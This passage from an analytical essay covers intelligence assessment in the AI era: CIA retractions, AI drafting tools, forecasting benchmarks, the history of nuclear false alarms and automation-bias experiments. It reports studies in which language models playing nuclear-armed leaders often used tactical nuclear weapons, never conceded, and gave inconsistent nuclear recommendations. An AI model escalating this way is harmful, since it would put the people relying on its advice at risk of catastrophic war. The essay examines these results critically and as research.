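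A second argument, about the damage, followed the strikes. News organisations obtained an early Defense Intelligence Agency paper that estimated, with low confidence, that Iran's programme had been set back by only a few months. Trump had already announced that the sites were obliterated. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, then cited new evidence of severe damage that would take years to repair. Both agencies could have been honest, since the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its paper within days of the bombing and the CIA had more evidence. Trump also had a fair complaint about the leak, which gave an early estimate more weight than the agency itself had given it.

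In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the general who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency. He did not publicly link the dismissal to the paper, but analysts could easily do so, and the next team with an unwelcome early estimate may wait for better evidence before sending it. Waiting would sometimes be prudent, but in a crisis the leader may need a rough estimate.

### The CIA corrects its own files

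In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal review under Deputy Director Michael Ellis confirmed the board's findings. CIA (2026) said the products fell short of professional standards and were not independent of political considerations. The agency released three of them with parts blacked out. They covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020), and women's role in white extremist recruitment (2021).

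This has some merit. An agency that openly withdraws bad work is better than one that leaves it on file, as happened with the RYaN reports. The three released products also date from three different presidencies, including Trump's first, which makes it less convincing that the aim was simply to punish the other party.

The first objection is that political appointees were judging whether analysts had been political, since Presidents appoint the board and the President also appointed Ratcliffe. In its statement, the CIA measured the three products against "the President's expectations" of an independent workforce, which is an odd way to judge independence because the standard comes from the President. It identified no factual error in any of them. By contrast, British agencies withdrew claims about Iraq because the sources had turned out to be unreliable, a reason that outsiders could understand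 and dispute.

Leaders are entitled to decide that analysts should not spend time on contraceptive shortages, but that is no reason to withdraw the findings. If the complaint is instead that the analysts slanted the evidence, the CIA should be able to identify the sentences where they did. A fairer test would mix disputed reports with ordinary ones, remove the dates, and ask retired analysts who had served under different presidents to grade them all without knowing which were disputed. Until somebody does that, the retractions could reflect quality control, political pressure, or quite possibly both.

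### When software writes the first draft

Two months later, in a speech on 9 April 2026, Ellis described how the CIA plans to write reports in future. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports his disclosure that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, one of more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can still check a text that AI generates. The public accounts don't identify the report's subject or its readers.

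The AI "co-workers" are due in all the agency's analytic software within two years. Ellis promised that they wouldn't do the analysts' thinking, but would "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts with professional standards. The first two promises seem hard to reconcile, because drafting key judgements means deciding what matters most and how sure to sound, which is much of the analysts' thinking. In a JIC paper, the key judgements are the conclusions on the front page, and a busy minister may read nothing else.

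The tool that checks drafts for political independence needs a definition of it, and whoever writes that definition will influence every draft. The argument over the 19 products shows how much people disagree about what political independence means.

Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, published a broader warning in June 2026. She argued that earlier technology mostly changed what analysts had to work with, while generative AI is part of the reasoning. It generates hypotheses and frames the problem before anyone has reached a conclusion, and does so again each time an analyst returns to it, so the analyst's job becomes judging the machine's reasoning. Pfaff expected this to push people towards mainstream interpretations, and feared that fluent text would sound more authoritative than it should.

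In the case of the missile garrison with nine empty sheds, an analyst might ask a model to summarise the signs that the missiles have dispersed. The model will list them, and her draft will discuss how far the dispersal has gone. If she had asked for every reason why trucks leave a garrison, the draft might have begun with the possibility that they had gone to the repair yard. The senior reviewer sees only the finished paper, and may spend an hour improving its confidence levels without noticing that it doesn't mention the repair yard.

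Pfaff was making an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and human colleagues also frame problems for one another. Her remedies are sensible and mostly easy to adopt. Analysts would mark which parts a model contributed and describe the prompts they used, which would at least let a reviewer see what they had asked. Agencies would use several models so that analysts didn't all reach the same answer, and would keep records for later inquiries.

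The effect on junior staff may be harder to repair. Pfaff worried that analysts who work with a model will have less of the back-and-forth with a mentor that teaches judgement. Today's senior reviewers learned by writing bad drafts and having someone criticise them. If software writes the drafts for the next twenty years, it isn't clear how the next generation of reviewers will learn to spot a bad one.

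### Could a model replace the senior judge?

The best evidence that it could comes from forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test asks people and models for probabilities of future events and scores them by squared error, as in the confidence tests described earlier, with an adjustment for difficulty. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. It projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take a year or so. The best scores on ConfidenceBench are further evidence.

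A good forecasting model would be useful to any assessment committee. It could estimate probabilities for a thousand questions overnight and update them all in the morning, and career concerns would not influence its estimates. The Joint Intelligence Organisation already runs crowd forecasting projects, and a model could contribute forecasts to them.

These scores are less informative about the questions that matter most here. A test needs questions that resolve fairly soon and in public. Whether a parliament will vote by March is a suitable question, but what an enemy leader privately intends may never be known. Squared error also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If no war occurs, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. That difference is negligible when averaged over a few hundred questions, yet a government would respond quite differently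 if the chance of nuclear attack rose from 0.1% to 1%.

Studies of simulated nuclear crises test judgement under pressure more directly, and their results are less encouraging. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident. The table shows the share of each model's games that reached each level of escalation.

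| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the scenario. It rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games and lost every one of those games, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won three-quarters of those.

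The predictions are most relevant to assessment. In one game Claude was well ahead on the second-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. It noted that desperation might change this but still predicted only a nuclear demonstration, and it lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack. Human analysts also make the mistake of mentioning a danger in the text and then leaving it out of the conclusion.

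The percentages need careful interpretation. Each model filled 14 seats in the tournament, so one game shifts its figures by about seven points. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to the accident rule, although some of his footnotes describe them as choices. The deadlines came with different stories, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. No people played the same games, and the models were older or smaller than the best now available. A game with a winner may also reward aggression that a real leader would avoid.

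A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers.

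GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. Repetition explains some of it. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup>). GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of Payne's games. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from playing to win against an opponent who retaliates, which suggests that a reassuring score on single questions is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a long crisis.

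The more worrying result for someone thinking of relying on a model is how often the answers changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also varied with the country being advised. Averaged over the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

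Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers or human experts to compare with, and that a multiple-choice question leaves out most of what diplomats do. When they added a "none of the above" option in a smaller test, all 14 arms control answers that used it proposed cooperation with conditions. Human experts might also have disagreed with one another, or given different answers a week later.

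Both studies mostly tested which action a model would choose, whereas an assessment describes what is happening, so a model that chose badly could still be good at assessment. On present evidence, a committee should see a model's forecast, along with how much it varies over many runs and the model's record on similar questions. The committee should still make the judgement itself, partly because nobody has shown that models are good at the rare and hidden cases, and partly because an inquiry can't call a model to explain the judgement.

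### Leaders who ask a chatbot instead

A leader can also skip the committee. At a conference in April 2026, Rebecca Hersman, who led the earlier work on provocative sensors, said that many policymakers don't understand or care how assessors work. Many are sceptical because of Iraq. When they can't see the sources and methods behind a conclusion, they may turn to their own language models as trusted advisers, according to *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), an account by NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute.

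This is one expert's prediction. Leaders have always gone around their officials to newspapers, old friends and foreign colleagues. A chatbot is more tempting than any of these because it answers within seconds at any hour, and leaders can ask it basic questions without embarrassment. It may also be useful. A minister who asks it to explain the difference between enriching uranium and building a warhead will probably ask her assessors better questions afterwards.

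The trouble begins when a senior reader asks a commercial chatbot for the judgement itself. The chatbot hasn't seen the secret reports, and it may not tell her how much that matters. How she phrases the question may affect the answer, and no colleague is there to notice. When Jensen and colleagues added two sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike to their escalation questions, one model's rate of nuclear answers rose by eight percentage points. She might also take the chatbot's agreement with the official paper as confirmation, but that agreement isn't independent if the analysts drafted the paper with the same model.

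A ban on the practice would be hard to enforce, and a leader who hides her chatbot is worse off than one who uses it openly. The assessment staff could offer her a better chatbot. It would answer from assessments that the committee has already cleared, show the stated confidence and any dissent beside each answer, and reply "nobody has assessed this" when that is true. The assessors would receive her questions by the next morning and learn what was worrying her. She might dislike having her questions recorded, and the staff would have to resist writing what they knew she wanted to hear. But they would know that she had asked at midnight whether the missiles had left the garrison, and could tell her about the repair yard before she telephoned anyone.

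## Judging a nuclear attack warning in minutes

An attack warning is a report from sensors or analysts that an attack is under way or being prepared. A minister who learns that a garrison has emptied can usually wait for another picture, but she may have less than half an hour if missiles are already in flight. No committee could agree a written assessment in that time, so officers on shift do most of the judging. The best-documented arrangements are American and centre on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado that interprets the signals for the other command posts.

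### From the sensor to the President

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, set out the steps after a Senate inquiry into two false alarms that June. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch. Some minutes later, radars on the ground detect the missile itself. Officers at four command posts compare their data, and if anything looks odd they hold a formal conference, which has up to three stages:

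| Stage | Who takes part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers; NORAD's commander rules on the threat | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 |

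Possible threats came up about once every four days, and none was an attack. When the senators reported, officers had never held a missile attack conference. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes much the same stages today, with a further conference to oversee the sending of nuclear orders.

A missile from Soviet territory would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers, puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes from satellites and about 15 from the early radars. It also quotes the former CIA director Robert Gates, who put the President's share of that time at three to seven minutes. The time budget below fits those figures, but how it divides the remaining minutes is only illustrative.

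| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the heat of the motors |
| 2–6 | Duty officers compare sensors and screens; bomber crews start their engines |
| 6–12 | More senior officers join |
| 12–15 | Radar detects the missiles or finds nothing; officers reach the President |
| 15–22 | The President hears the options and decides |
| 22–27 | Officers encode, send and verify the order |
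| 27–30 | American missiles leave their silos before the first warheads land |

A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would leave far less time. On 3 October 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, which was mistaken for a missile launched off Oregon. The Pentagon rang Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

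The main protection against such errors is dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor should agree. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects a solid object, so whatever misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other. Two infrared satellites would give weaker protection, because the same glare could mislead both. Hays says the rule is still in force, although he thinks a satellite warning alone might be enough to wake the President. Waiting for agreement also takes time, since in the budget above the radar cannot confirm anything until half the flight is over.

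### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles on their way. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert before officials realised that the moon rising over Norway had caused the warning. In the National Security Archive's account, officers quickly recognised the report as false. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York that week for the United Nations General Assembly, which made it an odd moment for Moscow to attack, but no radar could detect that. In a popular version of the story, which may have been embellished in retelling, a senior NORAD officer asked where Khrushchev was. NORAD's officers decided the matter among themselves. The cause of the false warning is well established, but it is less clear how alarmed the officers were.

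On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards the explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote for President Carter. A simulated attack had got into the live display, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. But officers at other command posts also received signals directly from the satellites and radars, and within a minute they saw that those signals didn't match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers ruled the attack false in under six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the President's emergency command plane, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations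 with Moscow were fairly relaxed, which made people sceptical from the start.

The sequence of events is well documented, but the cause is less certain. Test software somehow reached the regular display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise fault. The National Security Archive calls the usual story, that somebody loaded the wrong tape, a distortion.

The best-known detail of these alarms is that Brzezinski nearly called the President, but the date of this incident is also uncertain. Lewis and colleagues date it to June 1980, and the National Security Archive dates it to November 1979. The Archive relies on Gates's 1996 memoir, which repeats what Brzezinski had told him. In that account, the telephone rang at three in the morning, which fits the June alarm, but the cause was an exercise tape, which fits the November one.

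Brown assured Carter that new rules on test computers had eliminated the chance of a repeat, but seven months later a different part failed. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's next report to Carter, describes how the count jumped to 200 and bomber crews started their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens also began to show an attack, and they soon listed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

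NORAD's own screen stayed clear throughout. Its computer constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. The officers were suspicious because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The procedures for such a conference also required preparing a command plane in the Pacific for take-off, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

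The episode lasted 32 minutes, slightly longer than a missile's flight. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers but asked whether they could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. The record of this episode is the best of the five because two senators and the defence secretary described the events separately within months. Even so, the suspected chip never failed again in tests, although the error recurred on 6 June when NORAD ran the same equipment to find it.

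In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five were too few for a real attack and knew that the system was new and little tested. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov made the judgement, although accounts differ on whether he reported a false alarm or simply reported no attack. The story seems to depend largely on his own recollections, and Moscow has apparently published nothing comparable to Brown's reports. Petrov's first reason was a theory about American strategy, and that reason would be weaker today. Hays writes that Russia's repeated nuclear threats may mean it finds limited nuclear use more attractive, and five missiles would be about right for a limited strike.

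The last alarm did reach a political leader. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket rising from Norway on a path that resembled an attack by an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and he conferred with his military chiefs until it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin told reporters about the briefcase the next day. Lewis and colleagues count this among their thirteen close calls, though specialists disagree about how serious it was. The radar had detected the rocket correctly, and the government already had the launch notice that would have explained it.

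### The same alarm on a calm day and in a crisis

The formula introduced earlier for the chance that an alarm is real shows how much these bits of outside knowledge matter. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm in 10,000 days. Suppose also that on a calm day the base rate, the chance of an attack before any alarm, is one in a million. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

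(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 1%.

In a severe crisis the base rate might be one in a thousand. The same alarm from the same system then gives

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.999) ≈ 91%.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the political situation can matter more than the sensor reading. The equipment is the same in both cases, and a foreign minister may know better than any officer on shift which case applies. This is probably the best argument for including political knowledge in the warning chain. Even in the crisis, a leader who launched on that alarm would have a one in eleven chance of starting the war by mistake.

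The same calculation shows the harm a mistaken leader can do. If the day is calm but she treats it as a crisis, she will put the chance that the alarm is real at 91% when it is actually 1%. If she believes, as Yuri Andropov professed to during Operation RYaN, that the other side is preparing a surprise attack, she might put the chance of an attack that day at one in ten before any alarm. After the alarm, she would be 99.9% sure that it was real. Petrov's false alarm came while RYaN was running, so some of his superiors might have been nearly certain that it was real.

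The assumed rate of one false alarm in 10,000 days is optimistic by the standards of 1979 and 1980, when NORAD held four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. One of them, in March 1980, concerned real missiles that the Soviets launched while training their troops. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible path of a missile launched from the Kuril Islands included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If each conference counts as an alarm, there was one about every 137 days. At that rate, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about one in 7,400 on the calm day and 12% in the crisis.

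### What a second sensor adds

Now suppose that a second sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. If both sound the alarm on the calm day, the chance of an attack is

(0.99<sup>2</sup> × 0.000001) / (0.99<sup>2</sup> × 0.000001 + 0.0001<sup>2</sup> × 0.999999) ≈ 99%.

This jump from 1% to 99% is the reason for the two-sensor rule, but it depends on independence, and a small shared weakness does a surprising amount of damage:

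| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also fool the second | Chance of a real attack when both sound on a calm day |
|---|---|
| None, apart from coincidence | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

The last row is like the copied reports in the launcher example. But one shared fault in a hundred is enough to leave the leader with roughly even odds, and the two sensors would still look independent in nearly every test.

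A second sensor can also help by staying silent. Suppose the first sounds the alarm while the second is working and detects nothing:

| Leader's estimate of the chance of an attack that day | After one alarm | After one alarm with the second sensor silent |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 0.01% |
| One in a thousand | 91% | 9% |
| One in ten | 99.9% | 92% |

In November 1979 and June 1980, officers saw an alarm on one screen while another showed that sensors had detected nothing. That combination would have justified doubt even in a crisis. But a leader who already expected war would still be 92% sure of an attack, so a second sensor does little to correct a leader's mistaken assumption that war is coming.

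### Software that merges the feeds

Software can combine all these signals into one picture before any person sees them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) gives the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to sit in separate systems, so nobody could see all of it together. Operators can now assess threats faster. Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal nuclear command systems. The two accounts probably differ in what they count as part of nuclear command, since a NORAD system that monitors airspace can influence a nuclear warning without belonging to the formal command system.

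Judging by the papers that Odom forwarded, whether such software would have mistaken the November 1979 test for a real attack would have depended on where it got its data. The simulated attack was in NORAD's display system, but the direct signals from the satellites and radars did not show it. Software reading those signals could have detected the conflict within seconds, while software reading only NORAD's processed output would have had no data contradicting the attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that the software would have mistaken the test for a real attack, and that argument does apply to a fuller exercise that put simulated data into every channel.

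The greater danger is a merged result that hides disagreement between sensors. If a screen shows only "attack: 90%", an official can't tell whether a satellite and a radar both detected missiles or the satellite did and the radar found nothing. Three hundred sensors can also look like 300 independent sources when many of them share a satellite link, a clock or a piece of software. One faulty chip after the point where the feeds join would affect them all.

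A merged figure may also lead a leader to count the crisis twice. Suppose the software takes account of troop movements and hostile speeches, sets the base rate at one in a thousand, and reports a 91% chance of attack. The leader knows that relations are terrible but doesn't know that the software has already allowed for this. If she raises the odds a thousandfold for the crisis, as the software did, she will be more than 99.9% sure. The screen should show the software's assumed base rate separately from the sensor evidence. It should also list which kinds of sensor have detected missiles and which are working but have detected nothing.

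NORAD's repairs in 1980 followed much the same idea. Hart and Goldwater record that NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the test message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's report with the direct signals before alerting the bombers. These changes were cheap and would work just as well with an AI system, provided that somebody still receives the sensor signals without the AI in between.

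### Luck, rank and better sensors

All five cases ended well, but they are suspect as evidence because if an officer had misjudged one of these alarms and a nuclear war had followed, few people would be left to study it. Five correct decisions are also a small sample. Even if people got 45% of serious alarms wrong, they would get five in a row right about one time in twenty (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05).

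Circumstances may have helped as much as skill. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence is easy to imagine, because the training launches of March 1980 fell between the two most serious American alarms. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June. GAO, Congress's auditor, was less reassured. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (GAO, 1985) blamed a faulty chip and lax test procedures for the false warnings, and GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right, since a bomber can take off in error without war being close. The cases show that people can catch such errors,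 but not how often they would fail to.

In four of the five cases officers made the decision, which seems to undermine the argument for political checkpoints. This disturbed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who complained that, according to reports, neither Carter nor the defence secretary had been told of the November alarm. Odom dismissed the complaint as propaganda in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, but it raises a fair question about who should know. However, a President consulted on every possible threat would have had 147 calls in 18 months, and would have been tired, and perhaps frightened or bored, by the time one mattered.

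Politicians can contribute more before an alarm than during it. They can make sure that the officers on shift know about notified launches, their own side's exercises and the state of any talks. Nobody had given General Perroots that kind of guidance before Able Archer 83. Giving the radar crews Norway's launch notice would have helped more than having another minister on the telephone to Yeltsin. Politicians can also decide in advance which alarms permit officers to move aircraft. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. They found no one who disagreed, although they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question.

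Better sensors would help avoid mistaking moonlight or sunlit clouds for missiles, but would not have prevented the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when the sensors worked and the fault lay in what happened to their data. The repairs cost more than $16 million, according to GAO, but the analyst Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued, though without setting off alerts.

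Rarer false alarms are also more convincing. If the hypothetical system improved a hundredfold, to one false alarm in a million days, an alarm on a calm day would have a 50% chance of being real instead of 1%. Officers who had never seen a false alarm would find it hard to doubt this one, even though such an alarm would be false half the time. No one could confirm the false alarm rate from experience, because a million days is more than 2,700 years.

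### Whether AI could buy time

Several recent writers hope that AI can give leaders longer to think. Messmer argues that a model can analyse warning data faster and more thoroughly than a person, which would leave leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Hays expects that well-designed AI could make the data clearer, so that more people could confer for longer. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, estimates that an American leader might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He wants leaders to use the time that AI saves to make better decisions rather than quicker ones. An earlier study for the US State Department, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), lists longer decision time among the possible benefits of AI and shorter decision time among the risks.

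In the budget above, officers spend about ten minutes comparing screens and bringing in senior people. If software cut that to two, the President could hear of the alarm at minute four instead of minute twelve. But the radar still couldn't detect a missile until it came into range, so for most of the extra time she would have only the satellite's alarm. She could use the time to telephone the other leader or move to safety. She might also become more convinced of an attack that hasn't happened, or feel pressed to act because the screen already shows 91%.

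The time AI saves may also be lost. US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but a faster decision leaves more time only if the deadline stays the same. Higgins worries that states will rush to automate and so leave one another less time to decide. Hays notes that hypersonic, regional and submarine-launched missiles may allow only minutes of warning in any case.

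The first argument for keeping AI out is the shortage of crisis data, which also limits the launcher software. Messmer makes this argument too, and adds that people may lack the time or information to challenge an AI's result and can't easily find out how a neural network reached it. Shanahan warns that a small error in one model could spread to others that depend on it, and that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He also expects adversaries to forge statements by political and military leaders. By the arithmetic above, a forged speech that persuades a President she is in a crisis could do as much damage as a faulty sensor, because it raises her base rate a thousandfold.

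Higgins proposes making sure the system still works without AI, which is clearly right. Higgins also proposes running several algorithms trained on different data. This would help with errors that come from training, but algorithms that read the same corrupted message will probably all report the same false attack.

These objections are strong against software that tells a leader whether an attack is under way, but weaker against software that looks for innocent explanations. The moonrise of 1960 and the sun's position in 1983 were both predictable from an almanac. In October 1979, a list of objects about to fall out of orbit might have explained the launch off Oregon. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its incoming data would have exposed the stray twos of 1980 at once, and one that searched government files could have found the Norwegian notice within seconds. Much of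 this needs only ordinary software, though a language model might help read letters such as the Norwegian notice.

An enemy could exploit a program that searches for innocent explanations by attacking during a notified launch or exercise, which is what the KGB feared. An innocent explanation should lower the estimated likelihood of an attack without cancelling the alarm, and officers should still wait for data from the other kind of sensor. The program also needs to report when it has found nothing and how many sources it searched, so that an empty result from a broken search isn't mistaken for confirmation of an attack.

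A leader who doesn't have to launch before the missiles land has much more time to decide. Hays describes three possible responses to a large attack: launching on warning, launching after the first explosions, or waiting until the attack is over. American plans include elements of all three, and the US government deliberately leaves its choice unclear. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so a President who waited could still retaliate, and explosions on the ground are far better evidence of an attack than anything on a screen. But she could lose most of the land-based missiles, many of her communications and possibly her own life before deciding anything. She would also have to choose this course years in advance, because her successors could follow it only if the government had paid for forces and communications that can survive an attack.

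## Making senior review more than a formality

The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had a second screen that contradicted the first. A minister who reviews a machine-supported finding often has only the finding. If she approves it in five seconds, the file will look the same as if she had spent an hour on it. Researchers have measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, but mostly among students and the general public, so they know much less about how often ministers and generals do.

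### West Point cadets and a machine that is often wrong

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025 for a tiny bonus in a compulsory course. The public group had done the same experiment in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

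Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy from the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to get the answer right. After each answer, the researchers usually showed them a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

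In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right and following it did no harm. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

That is encouraging, but the public group got only 52% of the practice rounds right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the cadets got 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. This probably isn't the whole explanation for the difference between the groups, because practice scores did not predict who would switch.

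The experiment also counts people as biased only if they abandoned a right answer, which leaves out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the machine and took its agreement as confirmation. It did not test whether people notice what a machine has failed to report, such as the launchers that fall below a detection threshold.

A real system would also be right far more often than this one, which was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system that rarely errs may therefore be harder to supervise than one that errs often.

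The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still under test, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. In this experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets were relying on a description that was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Trained people apparently respond to a statement about testing, which is a good reason to make sure any such statement on an intelligence product is true.

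People can also reject a machine's correct answer, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that their combat system had identified as civilian. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and report it in about 45% of rounds for both groups. That figure is probably far too high, because the number of rounds suggests it includes people who already had the right answer and kept it.

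The public group came from a survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. In that survey, people's reliance on the machine varied with their knowledge of AI in a pattern the researchers compare to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. The cadets knew more about AI than the matched public group, and Kahn and colleagues think their training may have helped, though they can't prove it. If the pattern holds for ministers, an hour's introduction to AI could make them more trusting of it. This is a guess, but governments could test it cheaply before relying on short courses.

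### How senior people receive a machine's findings

Hughes and colleagues came closest to studying real decision-makers. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, and gave 16 senior British officials an invented election security crisis with made-up findings from a plausible AI system. The officials questioned the AI's findings much harder than they would have questioned other intelligence, and asked for confirmation from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause, and thought its findings could justify an investigation but not high-stakes action.

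The officials who understood the technology led the discussion, and those who didn't were left out of parts of it. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." A committee of ten could therefore have only two members who actually review the matter before it.

The officials knew that researchers were watching and that the findings came from AI, which may have made them more careful than usual. In ordinary work, an AI finding may reach them inside a written assessment, and they are expected to accept its confidence rating without questioning it. Hughes and colleagues did not measure whether the officials could catch an error.

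A workshop by the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, found a more worrying habit. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups from the think tank's network of younger leaders played the same nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third added warnings at points where bias might affect a decision.

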